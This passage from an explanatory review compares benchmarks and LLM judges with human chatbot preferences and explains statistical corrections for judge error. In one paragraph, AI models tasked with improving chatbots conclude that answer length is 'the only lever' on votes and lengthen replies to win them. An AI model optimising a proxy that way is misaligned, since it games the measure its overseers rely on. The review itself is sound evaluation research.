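|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Answer real users' requests | Judge | 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard | Answer difficult requests | Judge | 0.85 | 0.47 to 0.96 |
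| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | Program runs the code | 0.82 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| GPQA Diamond | Choose an answer to a science question | Answer key | 0.77 | 0.27 to 0.94 |
| AIME 2026 | Solve competition maths problems | Answer key | 0.10 | −0.57 to 0.69 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Solve competition maths problems | Answer key | −0.30 | −0.78 to 0.41 |

The two benchmarks that best predicted people's preferences both use a judge, but this doesn't show that judging free-form answers is better than multiple choice in general. AIME isn't multiple choice either, since the chatbot has to work out a number, but its scores were almost unrelated to people's preferences. SciCode, which doesn't use a judge, did nearly as well as Arena-Hard. WildBench and GPQA differ in subject as well as format, so a fair test of format would need the same questions in both formats.

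The subject matter of *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) probably helped it a good deal in predicting which chatbots people prefer. It took its requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and most of the questions in the voting site's bank came from WildChat too. Only 12% of the questions people asked were about maths, and few would have resembled a competition problem.

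WildBench's result is surprising because its judge here was GPT-6 Luna, whose ranking was the furthest from people's in Han and Kim's test. WildBench gives the judge a checklist for each request and averages its scores over about 1,000 requests. Some of the ten chatbots also had obvious faults, such as replying in a sentence or two, which a judge may detect even if it is poor at comparing strong models.

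### How much ten chatbots can show

The intervals in the table are wide because a correlation between two rankings of ten is easily changed by one or two chatbots. The usual way to estimate the interval converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{interval for } z:\ z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For GPQA, *r* is 0.77, so *z* is 1.02. With ten chatbots, the margin is 0.74, so *z* ranges from 0.28 to 1.76, which corresponds to correlations from 0.27 to 0.94. A hundred chatbots with the same correlation would narrow the correlation range to about 0.68 to 0.84.

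The evidence that WildBench was better than GPQA is borderline. Williams's test, which allows for both being compared with the same human ratings, gives a p-value just over 0.05. Their intervals overlap, but the overlap doesn't account for the shared ratings, so it doesn't by itself show that the two are equally good. WildBench also had the best result of many benchmarks, and such a result is usually partly due to luck.

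GPQA's correlation with human ratings is partly due to how it was scored. A program looks for a final line such as "Answer: C" and marks the answer wrong if the line is missing. The chatbot that Step 5 Preview trained left out the line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. The one that Muse Spark 1.3 trained left it out in 1,335, often because it reached its length limit while reasoning, and scored 10.3%. People also rated these two chatbots near the bottom, so their formatting failures made GPQA look like a better predictor of people's preferences.

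Without those two chatbots, GPQA's correlation with people's style-adjusted ratings falls from 0.71 to 0.50, while WildBench's correlation for the same eight remaining chatbots is 0.90. GPQA scores may therefore have reflected some chatbots' failure to follow instructions or finish their answers, which people also dislike, more than differences in scientific knowledge.

### Voters' taste for length

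The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes in which people picked a winner and the answers differed in length. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. A chatbot's median answer length correlated at 0.78 with its rating, so ranking the chatbots by word count would have worked about as well as ranking them by GPQA score.

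Longer answers may win because they contain more useful information or because they look more thorough. Style control tries to separate a chatbot's quality from its style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots)}}$$

As before, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the chatbots' strengths. Each *z* describes how two answers differ in one feature, and each $\gamma$ is how much voters care about that feature. Huang and colleagues used the four features that Arena uses: length, headers, list items and bold text. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens differ by 200/400, or 0.5. They then expressed the result in standard deviations.

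In the first round of voting, the estimates were 0.29 for list items, 0.22 for bold text, 0.17 for length and about 0 for headers. One standard deviation more list items therefore multiplied an answer's odds of winning by $e^{0.29}$, or about 1.34. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds by only 1.18, even though longer answers won 72% of the time. The estimate for length may be low because the formula estimates strength and style together. If a chatbot almost always writes longer answers than its rivals, its wins can raise its estimated strength instead of the estimate for length.

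Adjusting for style changed the ratings considerably. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. NVIDIA's chatbot, which the researchers included for reference, fell from 1,182 to 1,094. The chatbot that Astra trained fell from 1,161 to 1,095, which left the two nearly level. The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained, whose median answer was only 61 tokens long, rose from 796 to 887 but remained last.

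If judges and voters both like long, well-formatted answers, a judged benchmark can predict votes partly because of that shared taste. The scores and adjusted ratings that Huang and colleagues published allow a rough check. After style control, WildBench's correlation with the ratings falls from 0.95 to 0.88, Arena-Hard's from 0.85 to 0.69, and GPQA's from 0.77 to 0.71. Arena-Hard's lead over GPQA disappears, so a shared taste for style could explain it, but WildBench's lead over GPQA hardly changes.

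A correlation of 0.88 is about as high as these data allow. The adjusted ratings of the ten chatbots span only 208 points, and each has a margin of error of roughly 50 points. Even a benchmark that measured people's underlying preferences perfectly would, on average, correlate at about 0.9 with ratings this uncertain.

Style control doesn't necessarily make a ranking more accurate, because it may remove some of the credit a longer answer deserved for including a step that the shorter one left out. The unadjusted ratings are better for predicting which chatbot people will choose, since people choose between answers as they are. The adjusted ratings are more useful for finding out whether a chatbot would still be popular if its rivals matched its length and formatting.

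### Improving a benchmark score and pleasing people

A benchmark that ranks different chatbots well can still fail to show whether a change to one of them improves it. The second round of the study tested whether benchmarks could detect such improvements. Each AI model received the votes involving its own chatbot, along with the questions and both answers, and had three more days to improve the chatbot. The researchers then repeated the benchmarks and held a new vote.

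Eight of the ten chatbots gained on NVIDIA's in the adjusted ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Their benchmark results changed little. For each chatbot, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's chatbot that it had closed, taking the median over 12 benchmarks. This share typically rose by two percentage points. The correlation between changes in this share and changes in human ratings was −0.19.

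The correlation's 95% interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.50, which is too wide to show that the two kinds of improvement are unrelated. Most of the changes in rating were also small compared with their margins of error, and this noise pulls the correlation towards zero. The individual cases are more informative. The chatbot that DeepSeek trained gained 172 points in human ratings but only 4 percentage points on the benchmarks, while the one that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained gained 68 points in human ratings and lost 18 percentage points on the benchmarks.

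Formatting explains much of the MiniMax-trained chatbot's loss. The chatbot left out the "Answer:" line in 1,435 of its 1,584 GPQA answers, compared with 80 in the first round, and its score fell from 48.3% to 4.7%. Users asking ordinary questions would have no reason to care about that line. The drop also changed how well GPQA matched people's ratings of all ten chatbots. The table uses style-adjusted ratings for both rounds, and most of its figures are calculated from the published scores.

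| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench (judge) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Arena-Hard (judge) | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| SciCode (running code) | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| SuperGPQA (multiple choice) | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| AIME 2026 (maths answers) | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Median progress on 12 benchmarks | 0.72 | 0.30 |

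WildBench is the only one of these measures that predicted people's preferences well in both rounds. Arena-Hard also uses a judge, but its correlation fell in the second round to about the same level as SciCode's. The three multiple-choice tests varied widely in how well they predicted preferences in the first round, and none predicted them well in the second. The chatbots' adjusted ratings were also closer together in the second round, spanning about 130 points instead of 208, which makes any ranking harder to predict.

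Even for WildBench, changes in score had a correlation of only about 0.26 with changes in people's ratings. The DeepSeek-trained chatbot improved in people's ratings, and its WildBench score rose by far the most. But the Step-trained and MiniMax-trained chatbots also improved in people's ratings, while their WildBench scores fell slightly.

Some of the AI models had noticed that voters preferred longer answers. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its chatbot's instructions and training answers to produce longer replies. The DeepSeek-trained chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its rating rose sharply even after style control, so the longer answers were probably better as well. But the Step-trained chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, and the Astra-trained one kept its place after cutting its median from 519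 tokens to 305.

### The case for ordinary benchmarks

Other studies have found that conventional benchmarks predict preferences well. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the most benchmarks, comparing 160 of them with human ratings. They paid 2,104 people to compare answers from four Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5, on about 11,000 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison from 1 to 7.

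Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. The strongest predictors included parts of MMLU on subjects such as nutrition and sociology, and several multiple-choice tests of common sense and reading. Social IQa, which supplied most of Wu and colleagues' questions, was among the weakest. Ratings of how models handled safety and attempts to provoke harmful answers tended to fall as scores on most benchmarks rose.

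The study has many human ratings but only four models, all from one family and differing mainly in size, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Larger models usually do better on most tests, and people usually prefer their answers, so almost any test on which scores rise with size will correlate strongly with human ratings. The study shows that benchmark scores and human ratings both improve with model size, but not whether a benchmark would correctly rank two models of similar size from different developers.

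Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but the formula could use about 150 scores and was fitted to only three models, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the result.

One exception was "language assistance", where human ratings had little correlation with most benchmarks. This category includes requests such as making the sentence "I need you to stop parking in my space" more friendly. With only four models, this could be chance, but a knowledge test would be least likely to measure this kind of task.

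### Choosing questions that resemble what people ask

*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) showed that existing test questions can predict preferences much better if researchers select them carefully. The researchers collected questions that people had written on the web. A program then represented the meaning of every question as a list of numbers and used these lists to match each web question with the most similar one in a pool of existing benchmarks. This produced a set of 4,000 questions with known answers.

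Models' scores on this set had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with their Chatbot Arena ratings, rising to 0.96 on a harder subset of 1,000 questions. Correlations for single benchmarks varied widely. They were 0.78 for GSM8K (school maths problems), 0.37 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google) and 0.28 for MBPP (a coding test). Ten of 13 benchmarks on general subjects had a correlation above 0.5, but only one of eight specialised benchmarks did.

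BoolQ shows that resembling real questions is not enough. Difficulty matters too, because a test that nearly every model passes can't separate good models from very good ones. To build the harder subset, Ni and colleagues favoured questions that models got wrong, giving more weight to mistakes by models that did well overall.

The benefit of the harder subset is clearest among strong models. For the ten models with the highest Arena ratings in the paper's results, the correlation between those ratings and benchmark scores is 0.92 on the harder subset but only 0.66 on the full set. The full set's correlation across all models is 0.93, partly because they include models as different as GPT-4o and MPT-7B, which people could also easily tell apart.

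Selecting questions raised the correlation for each of the ten benchmarks that the researchers examined separately, especially Social IQa. However, many of the original scores came from public leaderboards, which didn't always cover the same models, so part of the improvement may come from the difference in models rather than the selection of questions.

*MixEval* supports using questions with known answers, but only partly supports multiple choice. TriviaQA, its largest source, supplies 31% of the questions and DROP another 12%, and both require short written answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo marked these against the reference answers and extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice responses. Marking written answers this way is close to the answer matching that Chandak and colleagues later proposed.

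### Exams in other languages

In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) asked people to vote between answers from 12 models to 57 open-ended questions in Estonian. They compared the votes with results from seven automatic tests, including multiple choice, and with the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge.

| Measure | Pearson correlation with people | 95% interval |
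|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 0.94 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
| National exams, multiple choice | 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.96 |
| Finding the word for a definition | 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| Correcting grammar | 0.48 | −0.13 to 0.83 |
| Summarising news | 0.44 | −0.18 to 0.81 |

The exam questions cover subjects such as history, physics and Estonian as a second language. Accuracy on them correlates highly with people's preferences, which is good evidence that multiple-choice accuracy can predict preferences, even though people voted on none of the exam questions. The judge had an easier task because it compared models' answers to the same open-ended questions that the voters saw. Scores on the news summaries predicted preferences worst, even though models wrote the summaries in their own words. A likely reason is that the researchers scored them with ROUGE, the older word-matching method.

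The exams may have predicted people's preferences well because the models differed greatly in how well they knew Estonian. People would notice poor Estonian in almost any answer, and a model with poor Estonian would also struggle to read the exam. In English, where most models are fluent, the same kind of exam might predict preferences less well.

In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) also found a link between benchmark scores and preferences, but its strength varied by language. They translated five benchmarks, four of them multiple choice, and compared the average scores of 17 openly available models with Arena ratings from conversations in each language. The correlation was 0.90 in Polish, 0.72 in English and 0.57 in Czech. Of the five benchmarks, MMLU correlated most strongly with the Arena ratings and TruthfulQA least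 strongly.

These differences don't necessarily mean that benchmarks work better in Polish, because the 95% intervals overlap. With 17 models, they are about 0.73 to 0.96 for Polish and 0.37 to 0.89 for English. The average across languages is more useful than their ranking.

### Why studies disagree about MMLU

Two studies compared MMLU scores with Chatbot Arena ratings. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a Spearman correlation of 0.56 for nine models. *Project MPG* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported correlations of 0.85 by rank and 0.77 by score for a different set of models. Lin and colleagues compared Arena ratings with judged benchmarks and answer length, but not with MMLU.

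| Study | Measure | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| *Auto-Arena* | MMLU | 0.56 |
| *Auto-Arena* | GPQA | 0.37 |
| *Auto-Arena* | Three existing judged benchmarks | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| *Project MPG* | MMLU, by rank | 0.85 |
| *Project MPG* | MMLU, by score | 0.77 |
| *WildBench* | Judged benchmarks | 0.93 to 0.98 |
| *WildBench* | Average answer length | 0.55 |

Chance could explain the whole disagreement about MMLU. With nine models, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.17 to 0.89, which includes both of *Project MPG*'s figures. The p-value that study reports for its correlation of 0.77 implies 12 models, which gives an interval of about 0.36 to 0.93.

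The judged benchmarks in *Auto-Arena* may not have covered the same nine models. With nine models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can't equal the reported 82.14% or 82.86%, but the first is possible with seven models and the second with six. If some models were missing, differences in coverage could explain part of the gap between MMLU and the judged benchmarks.

How well a benchmark's ranking matches the Arena's also depends on the models' range of ability. Seven of the nine models in *Auto-Arena* had Arena ratings between 1,093 and 1,189, according to *MixEval*. Four of them were within 21 points of one another, a gap at which the stronger model would win only about 53% of votes. Small errors in a benchmark can easily reverse the order of models this close. *Project MPG* included a wider range, from small models such as Gemma 2 9B to the leading models of 2024, which makes the models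 easier to rank.

A narrow range can also come from how the models were made. Ni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the scores of base models and of the chatbots developers had made from them, so their test mostly measures what models learned before they were trained to chat. The ten chatbots in *RSI Arena* all began with the same knowledge, which removes the main difference such a test detects. This may be why MMLU-Pro did so badly there, and it means the result doesn't contradict the high correlations among models from different developers.

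The mix of topics probably also explains some of the differences. Lin and colleagues compared WildBench with Arena ratings based only on difficult English requests, which are similar to WildBench's own. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite a similar effect for culture. A Korean test written from local sources correlated at 0.94 with a human ranking of models, compared with 0.86 for a translated version of MMLU.

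The *WildBench* results suggest that the automated judge agreed with Arena voters in 2024 partly because both favored longer answers, but they don't show how much this mattered. Across 14 models, answer length alone had a correlation of 0.55 with Arena ratings. Correcting AlpacaEval's scores for length barely changed their correlation with Arena ratings (0.952 before, 0.951 after), and among the top six models it raised the correlation from 0.865 to 0.892. If the judge had matched voters mainly because both favored longer answers, the correction should have lowered these correlations.

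### What newer comparisons add

Results from 2026 suggest that the very high correlations of 2024 don't always carry over to newer models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studied rankings in which a judge compares every model with one fixed model, called the anchor. On average, these rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's, so about 74% of pairs of models were in the same order. As a Spearman correlation, this would be roughly 0.67.

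The choice of anchor made some difference, but even with the better anchors, agreement with the human ranking was only about 0.5. The anchor-based rankings agreed much more closely, at 0.90, with the judge's rankings from comparing every pair of models directly. Most of the disagreement with people therefore came from the judge or the questions rather than from using an anchor. Arena has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, so the human ranking in this comparison probably includes that adjustment.

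*JudgeArena* (2026) instead had a judge decide 2,000 real Arena contests among 20 models, so the judge and the voters saw the same questions and answers. Its verdicts produced ratings that differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points per model. The paper calls this a faithful approximation. The judge's ratings are accurate enough to separate models that are far apart, but many neighbouring models are less than 54 points apart, a lead that corresponds to winning about 58% of votes.

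Automatic scores can also match preferences closely on a narrow topic. *PersistBench* (2026) measured how often models misused what they remembered about a user, for example by bringing up an unrelated private detail. Across eight models, those that failed less often tended to get higher human ratings, with a correlation of about −0.9 between failure rate and rating. The human ratings came from only 150 comparisons, so the exact figure is uncertain.

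All of these comparisons treat human preference as a single ranking, which, as *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) points out, assumes that users broadly want the same things. Some evidence suggests they don't. *SlopBench* (2026) cites work by Garbacea and colleagues, who made a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena voters. With the Bradley–Terry model, the individual rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall one, and 57% of voters had a correlation near or below zero.

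That figure probably exaggerates how much people differ. One person casts far fewer votes than a whole site, so an individual ranking is very noisy. When the researchers used Elo ratings, which update a model's score a little after each vote, the average correlation rose to 0.43. The true level of agreement is hard to determine from so few votes per person, but even with a correlation of 0.43, many users could prefer a chatbot other than the top-ranked one.

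## How can an imperfect judge be checked and corrected?

Because judges' agreement with people varies so much between tasks, researchers need some human ratings from their own task to test a judge. They can use the same ratings to correct the judge's scores for its typical mistakes.

### Testing a judge on the task itself

Suppose a developer wants a judge to decide whether a chatbot's replies to upset customers are tactful. The first step is to write down what "tactful" means. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) suggests also listing what a reply should never do, such as blame the customer, because faults are often easier to describe.

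Several people then rate a random sample of the chatbot's real replies. *LLJ Cards* recommends adding some difficult cases. It is best to report results on these separately, because combining them with the random sample would make the judge look worse than it is on ordinary replies.

The developer next measures how well the raters agree with one another. If they barely agree, the definition may be too vague.

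The developer tests the finished judge on rated replies that were not used to write its prompt. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 replies, and each would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87% by luck. Testing the chosen prompt on new replies removes this upward bias. The developer can also use the new replies to compare the judge with a held-out human rater or to run the alternative annotator test.

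The last checks are to swap the order of answers (if the judge compares pairs), pad some answers with worthless text, and have the judge assess the same answers several times. These checks need no human ratings, so a developer with many candidate judges could run them first to discard the worst.

Norman and colleagues propose a shorter protocol with five steps. Researchers should report kappa or alpha as the main result, run each comparison in both orders, and repeat it at least three times. They should also use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers, and check that a very consistent judge doesn't favour one position. *LLJ Cards* instead offers 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, early trials, the final setup and the evaluation of the judge.

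| Step | Norman and colleagues' protocol | *LLJ Cards* |
|---|---|---|
| Define the quality | Not included | Nine questions, including whether to measure it at all |
| Collect human ratings from the real task | Not required | Asks how researchers built the test set |
| Measure human–human agreement | Not included | No specific question |
| Test on held-out items | Not included | No specific question |
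| Swap the order | Required | Asks generally about reliability |
| Test the effect of length | Not included | No specific question |
| Repeat the verdicts | At least three runs | Asks generally about reliability |

The shorter protocol is cheap because researchers can complete it with public data, but a judge could pass every step and still be poor at recognising tact. Its limit on position bias is also generous. A very consistent judge can have a bias of up to 0.10, which means choosing one slot 60% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2, which chose one slot 59% of the time, would just meet this limit.

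The cards are better at exposing a vague definition or a test set borrowed from another task. But they have no pass marks, so a researcher could answer all 45 questions and still use a bad judge. The questions also cover how often researchers will re-test a judge that stays in use, which matters because companies sometimes update the models behind their services without announcing it.

### Correcting the pass rate

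Suppose the judge passes 55% of 1,000 replies. On the replies that people rated, it recognised 90% of the good ones and rejected 70% of the bad ones. Its passes therefore include 90% of the good replies and 30% of the bad ones, and we can work backwards to the true share of good replies, $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_{\text{bad}} - 1}{q_{\text{good}} + q_{\text{bad}} - 1} = \frac{0.55 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} \approx 0.42$$

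Here $p$ is the judge's pass rate, $q_{\text{good}}$ is the share of good replies it passes, and $q_{\text{bad}}$ is the share of bad replies it rejects. As a check on the result, if there are 417 good replies and 583 bad ones, the judge passes 375 of the good and 175 of the bad, for a total of 550.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and uses the same two rates as an illustration. A judge with those rates gives the correct raw pass rate only when 75% of replies are good. The raw rate is too high below that point and too low above it. The judge also understates improvements, since a real gain of 10 percentage points raises its pass rate by only 6.

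### How precise is the corrected figure?

The two rates come from a limited number of human ratings, so they are uncertain too. If people rated $m_{\text{good}}$ good replies and $m_{\text{bad}}$ bad ones, and the judge scored $n$ others, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is approximately:

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_{\text{bad}}(1-q_{\text{bad}})}{m_{\text{bad}}} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_{\text{good}}(1-q_{\text{good}})}{m_{\text{good}}}}{(q_{\text{good}} + q_{\text{bad}} - 1)^2}$$

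The first term in the numerator is the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, and the other two are the uncertainty in its error rates. Dividing by the denominator, which is 0.36 here, makes the total nearly three times as large. The table shows results for 1,000 judged replies. The last row assumes that people rate 200 random replies without a judge and find 42% of them good.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
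|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 55% | 52% to 58% |
| Corrected, with both error rates known exactly | 42% | 37% to 47% |
| Corrected, with rates from 100 good and 100 bad replies | 42% | 31% to 53% |
| People only, 200 random replies | 42% | 35% to 48% |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true value. Having the judge score more replies would barely narrow the interval for the corrected estimate. Even an unlimited number would leave it at 32% to 51%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the error rates, especially the 70%.

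The correction also gives a wider interval than using 200 human ratings directly. Lee and colleagues worked out that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers can give a narrower interval than the human ratings alone only if it is right at least 85% of the time, and even then only when about half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for judges.

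The correction removed most of the bias. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Arena, and correcting the estimates brought them closer to the human win rates for all six. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to rank models of similar quality.

A correction can also depend on very few observed mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 other pairs. If it had called 5% of those pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%, and that reduction would rest mainly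 on the three dissimilar pairs it had misclassified. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty by resampling the error rates thousands of times.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

Researchers often want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model, which would save a lot of human work. This is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on each model's answers. Those rates could easily differ for a model that writes fluent, confident, wrong answers.

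Suppose two chatbots each give good replies 42% of the time. The judge rejects 70% of the first chatbot's bad replies but only 50% of the second's, because the second sounds more polite. The judge passes 55% of the first chatbot's replies and 67% of the second's. If the developer applies the first chatbot's error rates to both, the corrected figures are 42% and 61%. The correction widens the false gap from 12 percentage points to 19.

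The gap grows because the formula divides by $q_{\text{good}} + q_{\text{bad}} - 1$, a quantity called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. The closer it is to 0, the more the formula magnifies any mismatch.

The problem was worse in a real example. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges assess answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but both judges were much worse at assessing its answers, with *J* at 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

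| Estimate of Gemma's lead (true lead: +4.8 points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, separate human labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The first two methods confidently picked the wrong model. Using separate error rates avoided a confident mistake, but the intervals were too wide to be useful, at about −64 to +53 points for one judge and −64 to +35 for the other. Only the last method, prediction-powered inference, correctly put Gemma ahead, but it greatly overestimated the lead.

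Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference between models and its uncertainty. A large difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates across models, but a small one doesn't prove that doing so is safe. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judges' *J* values didn't clearly differ between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

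### Combining many judge scores with a few human ratings

A few human ratings give an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while many judge scores give a precise but biased one, as *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. It starts from the human average and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

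$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{H}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{J}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

$\bar{H}_{\text{rated}}$ is the average human rating on the sample. $\bar{J}_{\text{rated}}$ is the judge's average on the same answers, and $\bar{J}_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on the answers without human ratings. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the judge predicts human ratings.

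Suppose people pass 42% of 200 random replies. The judge passes 57% of those 200 but 55% of the other 800, so the sample probably contains slightly better replies than the rest. With the judge from the earlier example, the best weight is about 0.47, and the estimate falls from 42% to 41%. The judge's leniency doesn't distort the result, because it raises both of the judge's pass rates by about the same amount.

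With many unrated answers, a judge reduces the number of human ratings needed for the same precision by roughly the square of its correlation with human ratings. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the ratings, and 0.7 saves about half. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.59, which would save up to 35%. With only 800 unrated replies, it saves about 28%, so 200 human ratings and the judge are as precise as about 280 human ratings alone. The margin of error shrinks from about 6.8 percentage points to 5.8, which gives an interval of 35% to 47%.

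Published savings in human ratings are often small. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied translation systems on six sets of human ratings. When comparing two systems, the savings depend on how well an automatic score predicts the difference between their translations of the same sentence. The average correlation was only 0.17 to 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 reduces the number of human ratings needed by about 6%. The average correlation was higher for individual translations, at 0.27 to 0.43. These averages include many weak, older methods, so a good model judge might save more.

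The larger benefit may be protection against a biased judge. When Gao and colleagues used only the scores of GEMBA, a model that judges translations, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals, which combine GEMBA's scores with human ratings, contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

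*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human choices between chatbot answers. If each answer in a pair wins about half the time, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13% of human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) showed that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can't save more than half the human labels, a limit that may apply to judges of the best models.

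Researchers can get much of the benefit without a correction formula. They sort the answers into groups by the judge's score, have people rate the same proportion of each group, and average the human ratings. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this with ten groups on three sets of human preferences in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026). It reduced the squared error by 7% to 38% compared with ordinary random sampling. The reductions for overall preference on Chatbot Arena were 7% and 14%, depending on the judge, close to the 13% implied by GPT-5.2's agreement rate.

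After Liu and colleagues grouped the answers, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 3.5%. They recommend starting with the grouped average, which is simpler. Fewer groups can work better when there are few ratings. In one test with 100 ratings, five groups gave a smaller error than ten.

A researcher could also collect more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes. That requires knowing where the judge is unreliable, and the judge's own confidence can be misleading. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, an automatic scorer was almost certain that every answer in its top group was acceptable, but people accepted only 77% of them. A rule based on the scorer's confidence cut the human ratings in that group from 25 to 5 and increased the squared error across the whole test by 72%.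 The same rule halved the error for another system.

Prediction-powered inference can still give false confidence when there are very few human ratings. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with 20 ratings, the standard test found a difference between two equal systems 7% to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the sign of randomly chosen differences to see what results chance would produce, stayed close to 5%. Most versions of the method also assume that researchers choose what people will rate without looking at earlier ratings. A voting site that uses past votes to pick the next pairs to compare needs a modified version, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

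According to Fiedler's account of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), prediction-powered inference is usually more precise than correcting for the judge's error rates, especially when the judge is poor. Its main drawback is that each new model generally needs its own human ratings. Error-rate correction can reuse old ratings, even when the new model gives a different share of good answers, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

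### Learning the errors of several judges

Another method uses regression to learn how a group of judges errs. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* describes a test by AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This gives a *J* of about 0.2, so correcting one judge on its own would magnify any mistake in its estimated error rates about fivefold.

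The researchers had people check the feedback from six of the models. They used the checked feedback from five of those models to estimate how often each judge accepted valid and invalid feedback, then combined the judges' verdicts to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid.

| Method | Largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 points |
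| Reject feedback if at least 4 of 14 judges reject it | 2.8 points |
| Regression with five human-checked sets | 1.2 points |

Majority voting helped little because nearly all the judges were lenient in the same way. Letting four judges overrule the other ten fixed most of the problem without a statistical model, but the best number of judges to require would probably differ with other judges or tasks.

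The regression was the most accurate, but the five sets took about 200 hours of human work. Humans had checked only six models, so there were few chances to test the regression on a new one. It also assumes that judges treat a new model's feedback much as they treated the earlier models' feedback, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. The regression estimates a model's overall quality, so a pupil can't use it to check whether a particular piece of feedback is right.

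### Screening judges without human ratings

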